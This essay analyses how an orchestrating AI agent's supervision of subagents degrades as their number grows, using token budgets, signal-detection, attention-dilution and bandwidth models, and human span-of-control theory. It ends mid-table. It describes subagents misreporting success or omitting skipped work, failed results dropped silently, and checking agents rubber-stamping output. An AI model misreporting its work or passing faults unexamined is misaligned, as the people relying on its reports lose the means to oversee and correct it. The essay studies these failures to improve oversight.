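# How much an orchestrating AI agent can oversee before its supervision gets worse

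## What an orchestrating agent sees of its subagents' work

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can search files, run programs or read web pages as well as write text. For a large job, one agent, called the orchestrator, can divide the task, assign the parts to subagents that it starts, and combine their results. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test of models in the orchestrator's role, formally describes the orchestrator as observing the current state of the work at each step and then picking an action. When it creates a subagent, it sets the subagent's role, model, tools and starting text. Subagents can work at the same time, and each returns its results to the orchestrator.

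An orchestrator supervises its subagents as well as planning their work. A subagent may make an error, claim a success it did not have, skip part of its assignment or break an instruction, and the orchestrator is usually the first reader who can object. Below, "anomaly" means anything in a subagent's work that a careful supervisor would stop to question. Management researchers call the number of people who report directly to one supervisor the span of control. An orchestrator may have a comparable limit, beyond which adding subagents makes its supervision worse. Whether it does depends first on how much of their work it sees.

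### One task, followed in tokens

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Its context window, which has a fixed size, is the text it can take into account at one time. Everything the agent works with must fit inside: its standing instructions, the user's messages, its own earlier replies and the output of its tool calls (requests to run a tool, such as a file search).

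Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and gives a token count for every item. The window holds 200,000 tokens. Before the user types anything, instructions, notes and lists of tools occupy 7,850 of them. The user then asks the agent to fix a login bug, in a message of 45 tokens. The agent reads four source files (6,900 tokens), searches the code (600), edits two files and runs the tests (1,200 tokens of output). By the time it announces the fix, its context has reached about 19,700 tokens, almost none of which the user typed.

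Now the user asks for a second job: have a subagent research how the code handles session timeouts, then fix the problem. The agent, now an orchestrator, writes a 120-token task message. The subagent starts in a fresh context window, with its own instructions but without the conversation so far. It reads 6,100 tokens of files and writes a 420-token report, which the orchestrator uses to make the fix and answer the user. Only the report and a few figures on time and tokens spent enter the orchestrator's context, not the subagent's transcript, which is the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool outputs.

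Saving context in this way is a main reason for using subagents. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a customer-support agent that needs to look up an order. The order history is more than 2,000 tokens long, but the agent needs only 50 to 100 of them, so a subagent reads the history and passes on the essentials. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, recommends summaries for the same reason and mentions context rot, the fall in a model's accuracy as its input grows. However, relying on summaries means that the orchestrator must judge work it has mostly not read.

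### What grows

As a job gets bigger, the orchestrator's context fills from three directions. Its own history lengthens with every plan, edit and reply. Each further subagent brings a further report. And tool output comes in, both from the tools the orchestrator runs itself and from logs or code that subagents paste into their reports. With *H* for the history (standing instructions included), *n* for the number of subagents, *r* for the average length of a report and *O* for other tool output, the size of the context is

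*C* = *H* + *nr* + *O*.

Suppose that 20 subagents each leave a 60,000-token transcript and return a 2,000-token report. The reports add 40,000 tokens to the orchestrator's context, whereas the transcripts would add 1.2 million. A 60,000-token transcript is not unusually long, since a sample log in Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* shows a subagent whose context had reached 167,189 tokens. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in 2026 that context windows generally top out at around a million tokens, and that benchmarks frequently show better results below 200,000. The 20 transcripts would therefore overflow a typical large window, while the 20 reports would take up a fifth of 200,000 tokens.

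The work an orchestrator leaves unread is therefore a bigger concern than a full context window. An orchestrator with a 200,000-token window and 20,000 tokens already in use has room for 90 such reports, although Anthropic warns users that many detailed results "can consume significant context". The orchestrator reads one token in thirty of what its subagents produce, however many there are, so each additional subagent adds 58,000 unread tokens. With 20 subagents, the unread total is 1.16 million tokens.

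When the window fills, the agent compacts its context by replacing the older part with a summary. In the simulated session, compaction reduces about 14,400 tokens of conversation to about 1,700, and the exact tool outputs are lost. If a later report contradicts one that arrived early in a long job, the agent may have only a sentence or less of the early report left.

Current systems run from a few subagents to several hundred, according to their developers' 2026 pages. Codex keeps at most six agent threads open by default and does not let subagents start others, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. Claude Code allows 20 subagents at once, and these can start their own, down to three layers. For bigger jobs, the orchestrator can write a script that starts dozens to hundreds of agents per run, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*. The limit is 1,000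 agents per run, and Claude Code warns the user when a run passes 25 agents or a projected 1.5 million tokens. *Agent Swarm*, from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, runs up to 300 subagents and more than 4,000 tool calls on a single task, while the orchestrator itself oversees 15 steps, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. Lin (2026), of the coding-tool company Cursor, discusses what goes wrong at 1,000 saved code changes per second in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*.

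Anthropic runs at most 16 scripted agents at once by default to limit the load on the user's machine, and OpenAI advises against deeper nesting because of cost, delay and predictability, so these caps are not measured limits on supervision. The orchestrator also sees only part of what its subagents produce. In a scripted run, intermediate results stay in the script's variables and only the final answer enters the orchestrator's context. In Moonshot's system, the subagents pass up only their key conclusions. Full reports from hundreds of subagents would be hard to fit in the orchestrator's context. Three hundred reports of 2,000 tokens each would total 600,000 tokens, and to fit them into 100,000, each subagent would have to keep its report to about 250 words.

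### Two ways to lose an anomaly

An orchestrator can miss an anomaly either because the subagent left it out of its report or because the orchestrator overlooked it when reading the report.

A subagent that runs tests can easily leave something out of its report. Willison recommends using one for large test suites because it can keep the full output to itself and send back only details of the failures. Suppose it ran half the suite, found no failures and stopped. Its report of "no failures" would be true of the tests it ran, and even an orchestrator with perfect attention would find nothing wrong in it, because the evidence that it stopped early is in the transcript.

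Sometimes the software between the agents omits failures from what the orchestrator receives. A sample script from Anthropic starts one subagent for each file in a project to check for missing login controls. If a subagent stalls on every attempt or hits an error it cannot recover from, the script records an empty value in place of its result, and the script's last line deletes the empty values. If six subagents failed in a run over 200 files, the orchestrator would receive 194 results with no sign that any were missing. It could not check the count against the list of files, because the list also stays inside the script. By contrast, the batch tool in OpenAI's Codex marks a worker's row in the results with an error if the worker exits without reporting.

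An orchestrator can overlook an anomaly that is in its context. In earlier versions of Claude Code, when a server error cut a subagent off, the software returned the error text as though it were the subagent's findings. The orchestrator had all the evidence it needed, but it had to notice that the text was an error message. Anthropic has since changed the software to label these failures. Harder cases involve several reports at once. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives an example in which one subagent reviews a program's security and another its architecture. If the security subagent finds a flaw in the login system that undermines the architecture subagent's analysis, each report may look sound on its own, and the orchestrator has to notice the connection between them.

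The two losses multiply. If the reports carry 80% of all anomalies and the orchestrator notices 75% of those, it catches 60% of the total. Longer reports can lower that total. If they carry 90% of the anomalies but the orchestrator, with more to read, notices only 60% of those, it catches 54%. These figures are invented, and whether attention drops that steeply is an empirical question, but they show why neither "report more" nor "report less" can be right in general. Nesting reduces the share of anomalies that reaches the orchestrator. If subagents have subagents, and each layer passes on 80% of the anomalies it receives, about half survive three layers. Anthropic compares the loss at successive handoffs to a game of telephone. Hierarchical summarization, in which agents summarize summaries until one reader can take in the result, carries the same risk by design.

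Anomalies that a report leaves out need a different remedy from those the orchestrator overlooks. To find an omitted anomaly, somebody has to go back to the transcript. Claude Code makes this possible by keeping transcripts in separate files for 30 days by default. The orchestrator can also resume a finished subagent with its history and question it, but a clean report gives it no reason to do so. Anthropic has therefore put some checks outside the orchestrator. In one permission mode, a separate classifier reviews a subagent's work and report before the orchestrator receives the report. A simpler scan marks passages that imitate system messages or mention certain permission settings, without judging whether they are malicious. These marks help the orchestrator notice text it has already received.

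### Misses, false alarms and finished tasks

Supervision quality here means the share of anomalies a supervisor notices at a given rate of false alarms. A miss is an anomaly the supervisor doesn't notice, either because the report left it out or because the supervisor overlooked it. A false alarm is sound work that the supervisor flags. The definition includes the false alarm rate because a supervisor could catch every anomaly by flagging every report. As an example, three imaginary supervisors each review the same 100 reports, 5 of which describe faulty work.

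| Supervisor | Faults noticed (of 5) | Misses | False alarms (of 95) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads with care | 4 | 1 | 5 | 94 |
| Passes everything | 0 | 5 | 0 | 95 |
| Flags everything | 5 | 0 | 95 | 5 |

The careful supervisor notices 80% of the faults at a false-alarm rate of about 5%, yet it gives fewer correct verdicts than the supervisor who never objects. This happens because faults are rare, and it makes the percentage of correct judgements a poor measure of oversight. Supervisors that pass everything also occur in practice. Anthropic reports that a checking agent told only to see whether some output is good, with no further criteria, will rubber-stamp it. It says the most significant failure of such agents is that they run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success.

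Most research on orchestrators measures how well the system finished its task, which does not show whether the orchestrator noticed faults in its subagents' work. An orchestrator may miss a fault and still deliver a good answer if another subagent did the same work or the faulty part did not matter. If a subagent breaks an instruction but still gets the correct result, the task score does not drop. An orchestrator may also notice every fault and still fail because none of its subagents can do the work properly.

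In 2026, the developer Jarred Sumner used Claude Code to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into another programming language. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* reports that hundreds of agents wrote the roughly 750,000 lines in parallel, two reviewers looked at each file, and 99.8% of the existing tests passed. These results are good evidence about the finished program, but judging how well the reviewers supervised would require knowing how many faults they caught, how many they left for the tests to find, and how often they objected to sound code.

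SwarmBench has the same limitation, although it studies orchestration directly. Gao and colleagues gave ten models the orchestrator's role on 400 problems of eight kinds and measured accuracy, time saved and cost. They barred the orchestrator from using tools, so it could not check a subagent's evidence. The best model averaged about 50 points out of 100 over the eight kinds, but only 10 on tracing the causes of system failures from logs and other records. A language model also graded how well each orchestrator split the task, delegated it and combined the results. Combining the results consistently scored lowest. Doing this poorly may well include overlooking faults in the subagents' reports, but it also includes merging sound reports badly. The scores cannot separate the two because nobody planted faults and counted how many the orchestrator flagged.

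## Mathematical models of why anomalies are missed as reports multiply

No one has yet planted faults in subagents' reports and counted how many an orchestrator flags as the reports multiply, so the clearest reasons to expect more misses come from mathematics. The models below differ in what causes the misses: the supervisor's tolerance for false alarms, the way a language model finds things in its context, the number of chances an error has to slip through, or the number of ways reports can conflict. The worked examples use invented numbers. Existing measurements mostly concern attention weights and artificial puzzles, not orchestrators reviewing real work.

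### One faulty report among many sound ones

Signal detection theory describes how an observer separates faint signals from noise. Applied to an orchestrator, it assumes that each report gets a single score for how suspicious it seems. Some sound reports seem more suspicious than others, so the theory models their scores as a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of faulty reports vary just as much around a higher mean, *d′* ("d prime"), so *d′* measures how well the orchestrator can tell faulty reports from sound ones. The orchestrator flags any report that scores above a threshold *t*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*, the orchestrator flags a sound report with probability 1 − Φ(*t*) and a faulty one with probability Φ(*d′* − *t*).

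Suppose that *d′* is 3 and that the supervisor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a single report, that puts the threshold at 1.64, and the chance of catching a fault is Φ(1.36), or 91%. Now suppose that the supervisor has *n* reports, one of them faulty, and still accepts only a 5% chance of any false alarm in the whole set. The false-alarm chance α that it can allow for each report has to satisfy

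1 − (1 − α)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 100 reports, α is about 0.05%, which raises the threshold to 3.28. The average faulty report scores 3, so the supervisor now lets most faulty reports pass.

| Reports | False-alarm chance allowed per report | Threshold | Chance of catching the faulty report | False alarms expected if the threshold stays at 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.64 | 91% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.57 | 67% | 0.5 |
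| 100 | 0.05% | 3.28 | 39% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 3.88 | 19% | 50 |

In this model, the supervisor reads the thousandth report as well as the first. The catch rate falls because the most suspicious-looking of 1,000 normal reports looks worse than the most suspicious-looking of ten, so the supervisor has to raise its threshold to avoid flagging any of them. *Visual Clutter Causes High-Magnitude Errors*, a study of human vision, describes the same explanation for why people find a target less reliably among more distractors. Psychologists had often taken this decline as a sign that people inspect items one at a time. On the newer account, the observer has to monitor every item because any of them may be the target, and each item adds its own noise.

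The loss disappears if the supervisor can investigate more false alarms. With the threshold left at 1.64, it catches 91% of faults however many reports there are, but it also raises about 50 false alarms in 1,000 reports. If checking each one means reading a 60,000-token transcript, the total is 3 million tokens. That is a lot of reading, although fresh subagents could do it. A supervisor that accepts an average of one false alarm per set of reports would catch 75% of faults among 100 reports and 46% among 1,000. Raising the threshold lowers the catch rate, so a falling catch rate does not by itself prove that an orchestrator has become worse at telling good work from bad.

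Better evidence in the reports would also help. To keep catching 91% of faults with the strict 5% tolerance, the supervisor needs a *d′* of 3 for one report, 3.9 for ten, 4.6 for 100 and 5.2 for 1,000. If attaching raw test results, for example, raised *d′* from 3 to 4.6, the supervisor could handle 100 reports as well as it had handled one. The supervisor is also more likely to catch at least one fault when there are several. At a *d′* of 3, with 5 faulty reports in 100, the strict supervisor still catches only 39% of them, but it catches at least one in about 91% of sets. That may be enough if one confirmed fault makes it recheck the whole job.

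These calculations assume that *d′* stays constant, but in human memory the comparable quantity falls as the number of items grows. *The rise and fall of memories*, a series of experiments on visual working memory, found strong evidence that people remembered each item less precisely with every item added to the display. If an orchestrator's *d′* fell to 2 by the time it had 100 reports, it would catch 10% of faults instead of 39% at the strict threshold, and 64% instead of 91% at the lenient one. Whether a language model's *d′* also falls depends on how the model reads a long context.

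### How attention thins out

Most current language models are transformers, which use attention to find information in their context. Before the model writes a token, each of its many attention heads scores every earlier token for relevance. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The head then passes on a weighted average of the information from those tokens.

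Say that one token matters, such as the word "skipped" in a report on a test run, and that it scores *D* points above each of the other *n* − 1 tokens. Its weight is

eᴰ / (eᴰ + *n* − 1).

With *D* = 10, eᴰ is about 22,000, so the token gets as much weight as 22,000 others combined. That is 69% of the weight in a context of 10,000 tokens, 18% at 100,000 and 2% at a million. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) derives the same kind of decay for a simplified form of attention, and curves of this shape explain 91% to 94% of the variation in its measurements.

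Keeping the weight steady takes a margin that grows by about 2.3 points with every tenfold increase in length. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, call the effect score dilution, and proved that guaranteeing a fixed weight against the worst possible distractors requires a margin that grows with the logarithm of the length. A language model might learn ever larger margins, but there is a limit to this too. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) had already shown that a transformer's output becomes less sensitive to any single symbol as the input grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, then proved that every weight must eventually shrink towards zero, under four assumptions:

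- The vocabulary is finite.
- The model consists of continuous functions, so that small changes in what goes into a layer cannot make its output jump.
- Each head attends to the whole context.
- The softmax temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the weights, is above zero.

Together these keep the scores within fixed bounds however long the input is, so the sum in the denominator outgrows any single term. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a single attention head to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on 16 items, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384.

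How soon dilution matters in practice depends on the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores. When Veličković and colleagues gave a code file of about 4,000 tokens to Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, this gap averaged 5.7 points. A head with that gap could give one token only about 7% of the weight at that length, even if all the other tokens had the lowest score. The widest gap in any head was 14.8, which in the same best case would allow about 72% at a million tokens. The larger Gemma 7B had a gap of 32.7 in one head, enough to make dilution negligible at any length now in use. The theorem holds for long enough inputs, but for the sharpest heads those may be far longer than today's context windows.

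Similar-looking text is probably a bigger problem for an orchestrator than length, since its subagents' reports tend to share a format, vocabulary and subject. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured attention scores in the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B, which make up only 1% to 2% of its heads. The passage containing the answer to a question scored 7 to 10 points above meaningless filler, but only 2 to 3 points above passages on the same topic that lacked the answer. Suppose a relevant token in a context of 40,000 tokens scores 8 points above filler and 2.5 above look-alikes. It gets 7% of the attention weight if all the other tokens are filler, but only 0.3% if a tenth of them are look-alikes.

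The researchers' accuracy tests fit this picture only in part. At 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell steeply when the first tenth of the distracting text became look-alikes and only a little more after that, as the formula implies. They then shortened the context step by step from 131,000 tokens to 47,000, removing only look-alikes in one series and only random passages in the other. Accuracy improved by nearly the same amount in both. If only attention weights mattered, removing look-alikes should have helped far more, unless random passages compete for attention almost as strongly. Something about length itself seems to reduce accuracy beyond what dilution in these heads explains. These tests also measure only whether a model can find an answer it has been told to look for, which is easier than noticing a fault nobody mentioned.

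### What softens dilution

The formula describes one head at one moment, but a transformer has many heads in many layers, and only one head needs a large margin to pass on the relevant token's information. An early layer can also combine "skipped" with the words around it and mark the passage as a problem. A later layer can then detect that mark, which may stand out far more clearly than the word did. The theorem of Veličković and colleagues covers models with any number of heads and layers, so these mechanisms can postpone the effect but not prevent it.

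Designers can also change the attention mechanism. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) compares a model with and without a correction that scales up its attention scores with the logarithm of the input length. At 64,000 tokens, the correction raised accuracy at retrieving a single item from 1% to 100%, but it raised accuracy at tracing a variable through a chain of assignments only from 0% to 21%. When Gao, Chen and Huang instead sharpened the attention of a model that had already been trained, accuracy fell at every proportion of look-alikes, probably because the model had learned to work with the original setting.

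Written reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, lets an orchestrator check its reports one at a time. It can ask whether report 17 covers every test and write down a verdict, and at the end it needs to read only its verdicts. But Bansal and colleagues point out that a reasoning token can carry no more of the evidence than its own attention weight on that evidence, so thousands of further tokens don't help if none of them attends strongly to the relevant passage. Going through the reports in order should help because the orchestrator asks about a particular place in its context at each step.

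Their own experiment nearly tests whether a model notices anomalies. They wrote bank logs of 25 to 500 operations, each with exactly one anomaly (a wrong sum, an overdrawn account, a lost update or a duplicate payment), and asked small Qwen3 models to name its type and the transaction. Accuracy fell sharply as the logs grew. Reasoning helped on short logs but made almost no difference on the longest. Attention to the relevant tokens also fell, and briefly retraining part of the model on each input kept both attention and accuracy higher, which supports dilution as a cause. However, finding a wrong sum requires checking the arithmetic line by line, so part of the decline may come from the amount of work. Every log contained an anomaly, so the experiment did not measure how often the models would report one in a clean log.

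### Limited bandwidth

Some anomalies can be found only by comparing separate pieces of information. In the earlier example of six missing results out of 200, no sentence in the reports is wrong, so the orchestrator has to check the results against the list of files to find the gap. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) explains why such problems are difficult by treating a language model as a communication channel with limited bandwidth.

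A transformer reads from left to right, so if its input is split at any point, its processing of the earlier part cannot depend on the later part. In the researchers' model, the answer depends on the full later part, a summary of the earlier part that is *a* bits long and prepared in advance, and *b* individual tokens from the earlier part, selected once the later part is known. A problem is easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of every length, and hard if the requirement grows with length. To prove that a problem is hard, the researchers construct so many different earlier parts that two of them must produce the same summary and the same selected tokens. They then find a later part for which the two correct answers differ. The transformer gives the same answer in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong.

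Their results translate loosely into questions that an orchestrator might ask.

| Question about the reports | Corresponding problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What did subagent 17 conclude? | Look up the item at a given position | Easy |
| Does an earlier report clash with the latest one? | Find one earlier item that pairs with the last | Easy |
| Do most of the reports agree? | Decide which of two values is in the majority | Hard |
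| Which finding appears only once? | Find the unique item | Hard when many different items are possible |
| Which file has no report? | Find an item in the first list but not in the second | Hard when many different items are possible |
| Does an early error affect the final result through other reports? | Find a path through a network | Hard |

The model overstates what real language models can do in some respects, since it assumes unlimited computation on either side of the cut and perfect knowledge of each token's position. Its crucial assumption is that real language models have a small, fixed bandwidth. Schnabel and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and do not know what would cause it, but their experiments support it. Versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini mostly did well on easy problems at every length, but none did better than guessing on hard problems at length 200. Similarly,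 with hotel reviews, the models found a negative review among positive ones much more accurately than they judged whether most reviews were positive. An anomaly that stands out within one report may therefore remain easy to find in a large set.

"Hard" here refers to the worst case. The researchers designed their test problems to rule out shortcuts, whereas an orchestrator whose reports split 95 to 5 can judge the majority from a handful of them. The result also changes when a model writes out its steps. Schnabel and colleagues proved that such a model needs a fixed bandwidth of only 2 bits and 3 tokens to solve any problem a computer can solve, because each step uses only a little information from earlier steps.

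Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that for three of the hard problems (majority, matching triples and network paths), the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input. They also tested GPT-5.2 on inputs of up to about 100 items. Its accuracy fell to the level of guessing without reasoning but was nearly perfect with it, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. When they turned off its internal reasoning and limited its written steps to 50 or 100 words, accuracy on triples and paths fell as the problems grew. An orchestrator that has just enough reasoning tokens to cross-check 10 reports may therefore need ten times as many for 100, and will start to make mistakes if its budget stays the same.

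An orchestrator can get around the limit more easily by using tools, which these proofs don't cover. If it writes a ten-line script to compare the list of files with the list of results, it will find the six missing reports regardless of the total number of reports.

Using subagents is another way to limit how much any one context has to handle. In *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) argue that if bandwidth is the bottleneck, the longest single context matters more than the total number of tokens. In their experiments, delegating parts of a job to subagents shortened the longest context on over 80% of tasks for the stronger models, but used more tokens overall. They measured context length and task success, so the finding supports delegation as a way of getting work done. It doesn't show whether the main agent noticed faults in the subagents' work, since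 that agent saw only their final responses.

### The hub model

Even a supervisor whose reading never deteriorates has more to catch as its team grows. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, which compares agent systems with the regulation of genes, includes a simple model of a central agent, or hub, that reviews the others' work. Each of *n* subagents makes an error with probability *p*, and the hub catches a share *d* of the errors (not to be confused with *d′*). The job fails if any error survives. One subagent's work contains a surviving error with probability *p*(1 − *d*), so the chance that at least one error survives is

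1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

With *p* = 5% and *d* = 75%, some error survives in 4.9% of runs with 4 subagents and in 39.5% of runs with 40. Without any review, those rates would be 18.5% and 87%, so the orchestrator is still useful with 40 subagents. But to bring the failure rate back down to 4.9% with ten times as many subagents, it would have to miss a tenth as large a share of their errors, 2.5% instead of 25%.

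If *d* falls to 40% as the team grows to 40, an error survives in 70% of runs. Banu assumes that *d* stays roughly constant, but that is in doubt. The signal-detection model gives one reason *d* might fall even if the orchestrator's acuity does not. With *d′* = 3 and a 5% chance of at least one false alarm in the set, the orchestrator catches 78% of errors among 4 reports and 49% among 40. Putting those shares into the hub formula gives failure rates of 4.4% with 4 reports and 64% with 40.

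The share *d* must also account for errors that the reports omit. In the earlier example, such omissions reduced the share of errors the orchestrator caught to 60%, and at that value of *d* an error survives in 55% of runs with 40 subagents. Banu covers such losses in a separate theorem on handoffs. It rests on a basic result of information theory, that a message cannot contain more information about a result than the sender had, and a summary will usually contain less.

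The hub model leaves out false alarms, so a hub that rejected everything would have a perfect *d* but never finish a job. The model also assumes that subagents err independently, although agents that run on the same language model and start from similar instructions probably share some mistakes. For a given *p*, shared mistakes reduce the number of runs with any error, because the errors cluster, but they make errors harder to notice, because the faulty reports agree with one another. Banu warns against inferring *d* or *n* from the error-amplification factors of 4.4 and 17.2 that other researchers measured in teams with and without a central agent, because those figures pool many tasks and architectures.

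### Conflicts between reports

According to Banu, a hub can check reports against each other at no extra communication cost, because it has to receive them all anyway. That is true of the communication, but the checking itself takes work. Each of *n* reports can be paired with *n* − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Four reports make 6 pairs, 40 make 780, and 300, the size of Moonshot AI's largest teams, make 44,850. (The management theorist V. A. Graicunas applied a similar count to human supervisors.)

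If any two reports have a 0.1% chance of conflicting, 10 reports contain 0.045 conflicts on average, 100 contain about 5 and 300 contain about 45. Conflicts grow faster than reports because the number of pairs does, so an orchestrator with a fixed amount of reasoning can check a shrinking share of the pairs. If it can make 200 comparisons, it can check all 190 pairs among 20 reports but only 4% of the 4,950 pairs among 100.

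Dividing the work so that each report overlaps with few others can prevent much of this growth. With four overlaps per report, 300 reports make 600 pairs to check. The orchestrator can also group claims by the file or function they concern and compare only those in the same group. This works less well when conflicting claims have no obvious label in common, as with the security and architecture reports described earlier.

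Some conflicts can't be found by comparing reports in pairs. Suppose three subagents each add a component that uses 40% of a server's memory. Any two of the components fit, but all three together need 120%. 100 reports can be grouped into 161,700 different triples, and matching triples is one of the problems that Schnabel and colleagues proved hard.

### What would refute these models

One experiment could test most of these models. Experimenters would plant known faults in some sets of otherwise sound reports, leave other sets free of faults, and vary the number of reports. The orchestrator would rate how suspicious each report is instead of accepting or rejecting it, so that the experimenters could measure its ability to distinguish faulty reports from sound ones separately from its threshold for rejecting a report.

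If the orchestrator's acuity (its ability to tell faulty reports from sound ones) is constant, the gap between its ratings of faulty and sound reports should be the same however many reports it reviews. So should its catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate per report. If the gap shrank as reports were added, that would show that acuity is not constant and that supervision had really become worse.

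Testing dilution requires varying the length and number of reports separately. If dilution causes the misses, 20 long reports should produce about as many as 100 short ones with the same total length and similar content, and text that resembles a fault should cause more misses than filler. In a model whose attention weights can be inspected, missed faults should also have received little weight. If the orchestrator missed faults just as often when its retrieval heads gave them plenty of weight, dilution would not be the cause.

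The bandwidth model predicts that faults visible within a single report will remain easy to find as reports multiply, while missing reports and narrow majorities will become harder to detect unless the orchestrator does more reasoning as the set grows. The conjecture of a small, fixed bandwidth would be wrong, at least for that language model, if an orchestrator without tools, written reasoning or any available shortcut could name the missing report as reliably among 1,000 as among 10.

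Plotting the logarithm of the share of runs without a surviving error against the number of subagents tests the hub model. If *p* and *d* are constant and errors are independent, the points lie on a straight line. If the points bend downwards while *p* stays the same, the orchestrator is catching a smaller share of errors as its team grows. An upward bend would suggest that subagents tend to make the same mistakes, or that the orchestrator catches a larger share of errors when it has more reports to compare.

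Planting conflicts between reports would show how the orchestrator compares them. If it checks pairs one by one on a fixed reasoning budget, and there are already more pairs than it can check, doubling the number of reports should cut the share of conflicts it finds to about a quarter. If the share hardly changes, it has a better method than checking pairs one by one.

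## Models of span of control in human organizations

Management theorists, economists and robotics researchers have tried to work out how many subordinates one human supervisor can handle. Their models count relationships, costs, delays or minutes of attention, but hardly any measure whether the supervisor notices faults. Their implications for an orchestrating agent depend on how closely the agent's limits resemble a human manager's.

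### Graicunas's count of relationships

V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant in Paris, published the best-known argument for narrow spans in 1933. *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937) reprinted it. Graicunas thought supervisors underestimate their burden because they count only their subordinates. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he has a direct relationship with each of them. He also deals with Dick in Harry's presence and with Harry in Dick's, and people behave differently in company. For the two to work together without him, he also has to keep in mind what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick. Two subordinates therefore create six relationships.

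With *n* subordinates, there are *n* direct relationships and *n*(*n* − 1) cross relationships between one subordinate and another. The supervisor can also meet each subordinate in the company of any selection of the others, which adds *n*(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) group relationships. The total is

*n*(2ⁿ⁻¹ + *n* − 1).

| Subordinates | Direct | Cross | Group | Total | Total if each pair or group counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
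| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 | 41 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 | 78 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 1,016 | 1,080 | 283 |
| 12 | 12 | 132 | 24,564 | 24,708 | 4,161 |

Graicunas concluded that a supervisor should have at most five subordinates, and most probably only four. He reached that limit by assuming, rather than deriving from the formula, that one person can watch at most 12 cross and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the numbers that four subordinates create.

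The count is also a poor measure of work, because many possible relationships take up no time. If each of the 24,708 relationships in a group of 12 took one minute a week, the supervisor would need 412 hours a week, but a week has only 168. For the 300 subagents in Moonshot AI's largest teams, the formula gives a number with 93 digits. Graicunas admitted that he could not give the different kinds of relationship comparable weights, and chose the highest count as the safest.

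He also accepted larger groups where subordinates' work is routine or is not connected to their colleagues' work, an exception that matters more for orchestrators than his limit does. A British general in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led similar infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974) likewise exempts the lowest level of supervision in business, where the work is controlled through each worker's output figures.

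### Wide spans or many levels

Simon (1946), in *The Proverbs of Administration*, objected that the advice to keep spans narrow contradicts another accepted principle, keeping the number of levels low, because narrower spans mean more levels for a given number of workers. He gave the example of a small health department in which all eleven employees report to the health officer. One consultant could reasonably find the officer overloaded and recommend appointing a chief inspector and a head nurse, and putting a medical officer in charge of the clinics. After this change, another consultant could just as reasonably complain of delays, repeated reviews and well-trained staff doing administration, and recommend abolishing two of the posts.

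Both reports are plausible, and the span-of-control principle doesn't establish which is right. Simon complained that its supporters had suggested three, five or even eleven subordinates without explaining how they chose the number. Graicunas had explained his number, but only by assuming the answer. Lyndall Urwick, who had helped him with the paper, defended narrow spans again in 1956. According to *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas* (Nickols, 2011), Urwick argued that confusion and indecision under an overloaded manager often cost more than a flatter organization saves. Comparing those costs and savings requires a quantitative model.

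In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson modeled how control weakens as a hierarchy adds levels. He defined control, *a*, as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If *a* is the same at every link, a hierarchy with *L* levels keeps *a*ᴸ⁻¹ of the intentions at the top. With *a* at 90%, that is 81% for three levels and 66% for five. His argument, quoted at length in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015), draws on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments with chains of people. In one, 18 people redrew a picture of an owl, each working from the previous copy, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat. Williamson argued that information passing up a hierarchy degrades in the same way as instructions passing down.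 A fully occupied executive who takes on more units also has to accept less detail about each.

Keren and Levhari (1979), in *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, modelled a different trade-off, between managers' wages and losses from slow decisions. They looked for the structure that minimised the sum of the two and did not account for accuracy. Tarng and Chen (1987), in *On the Optimum Structure of the Hierarchy in an Organisation*, extended the model but also left out quality, because they knew of no satisfactory way to measure it. Neither model can therefore show the span at which a supervisor starts to miss things.

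An example with 100 workers combines the two approaches. Each manager needs one minute per subordinate to process a round of reports, and each level waits for the level below it. The share of information that survives each handoff is an invented figure, set higher for managers with fewer subordinates on the assumption that they read more carefully.

| | One manager | Spans of 10 | Spans of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
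| Managers needed | 1 | 11 | 25 |
| Handoffs from worker to top | 1 | 2 | 3 |
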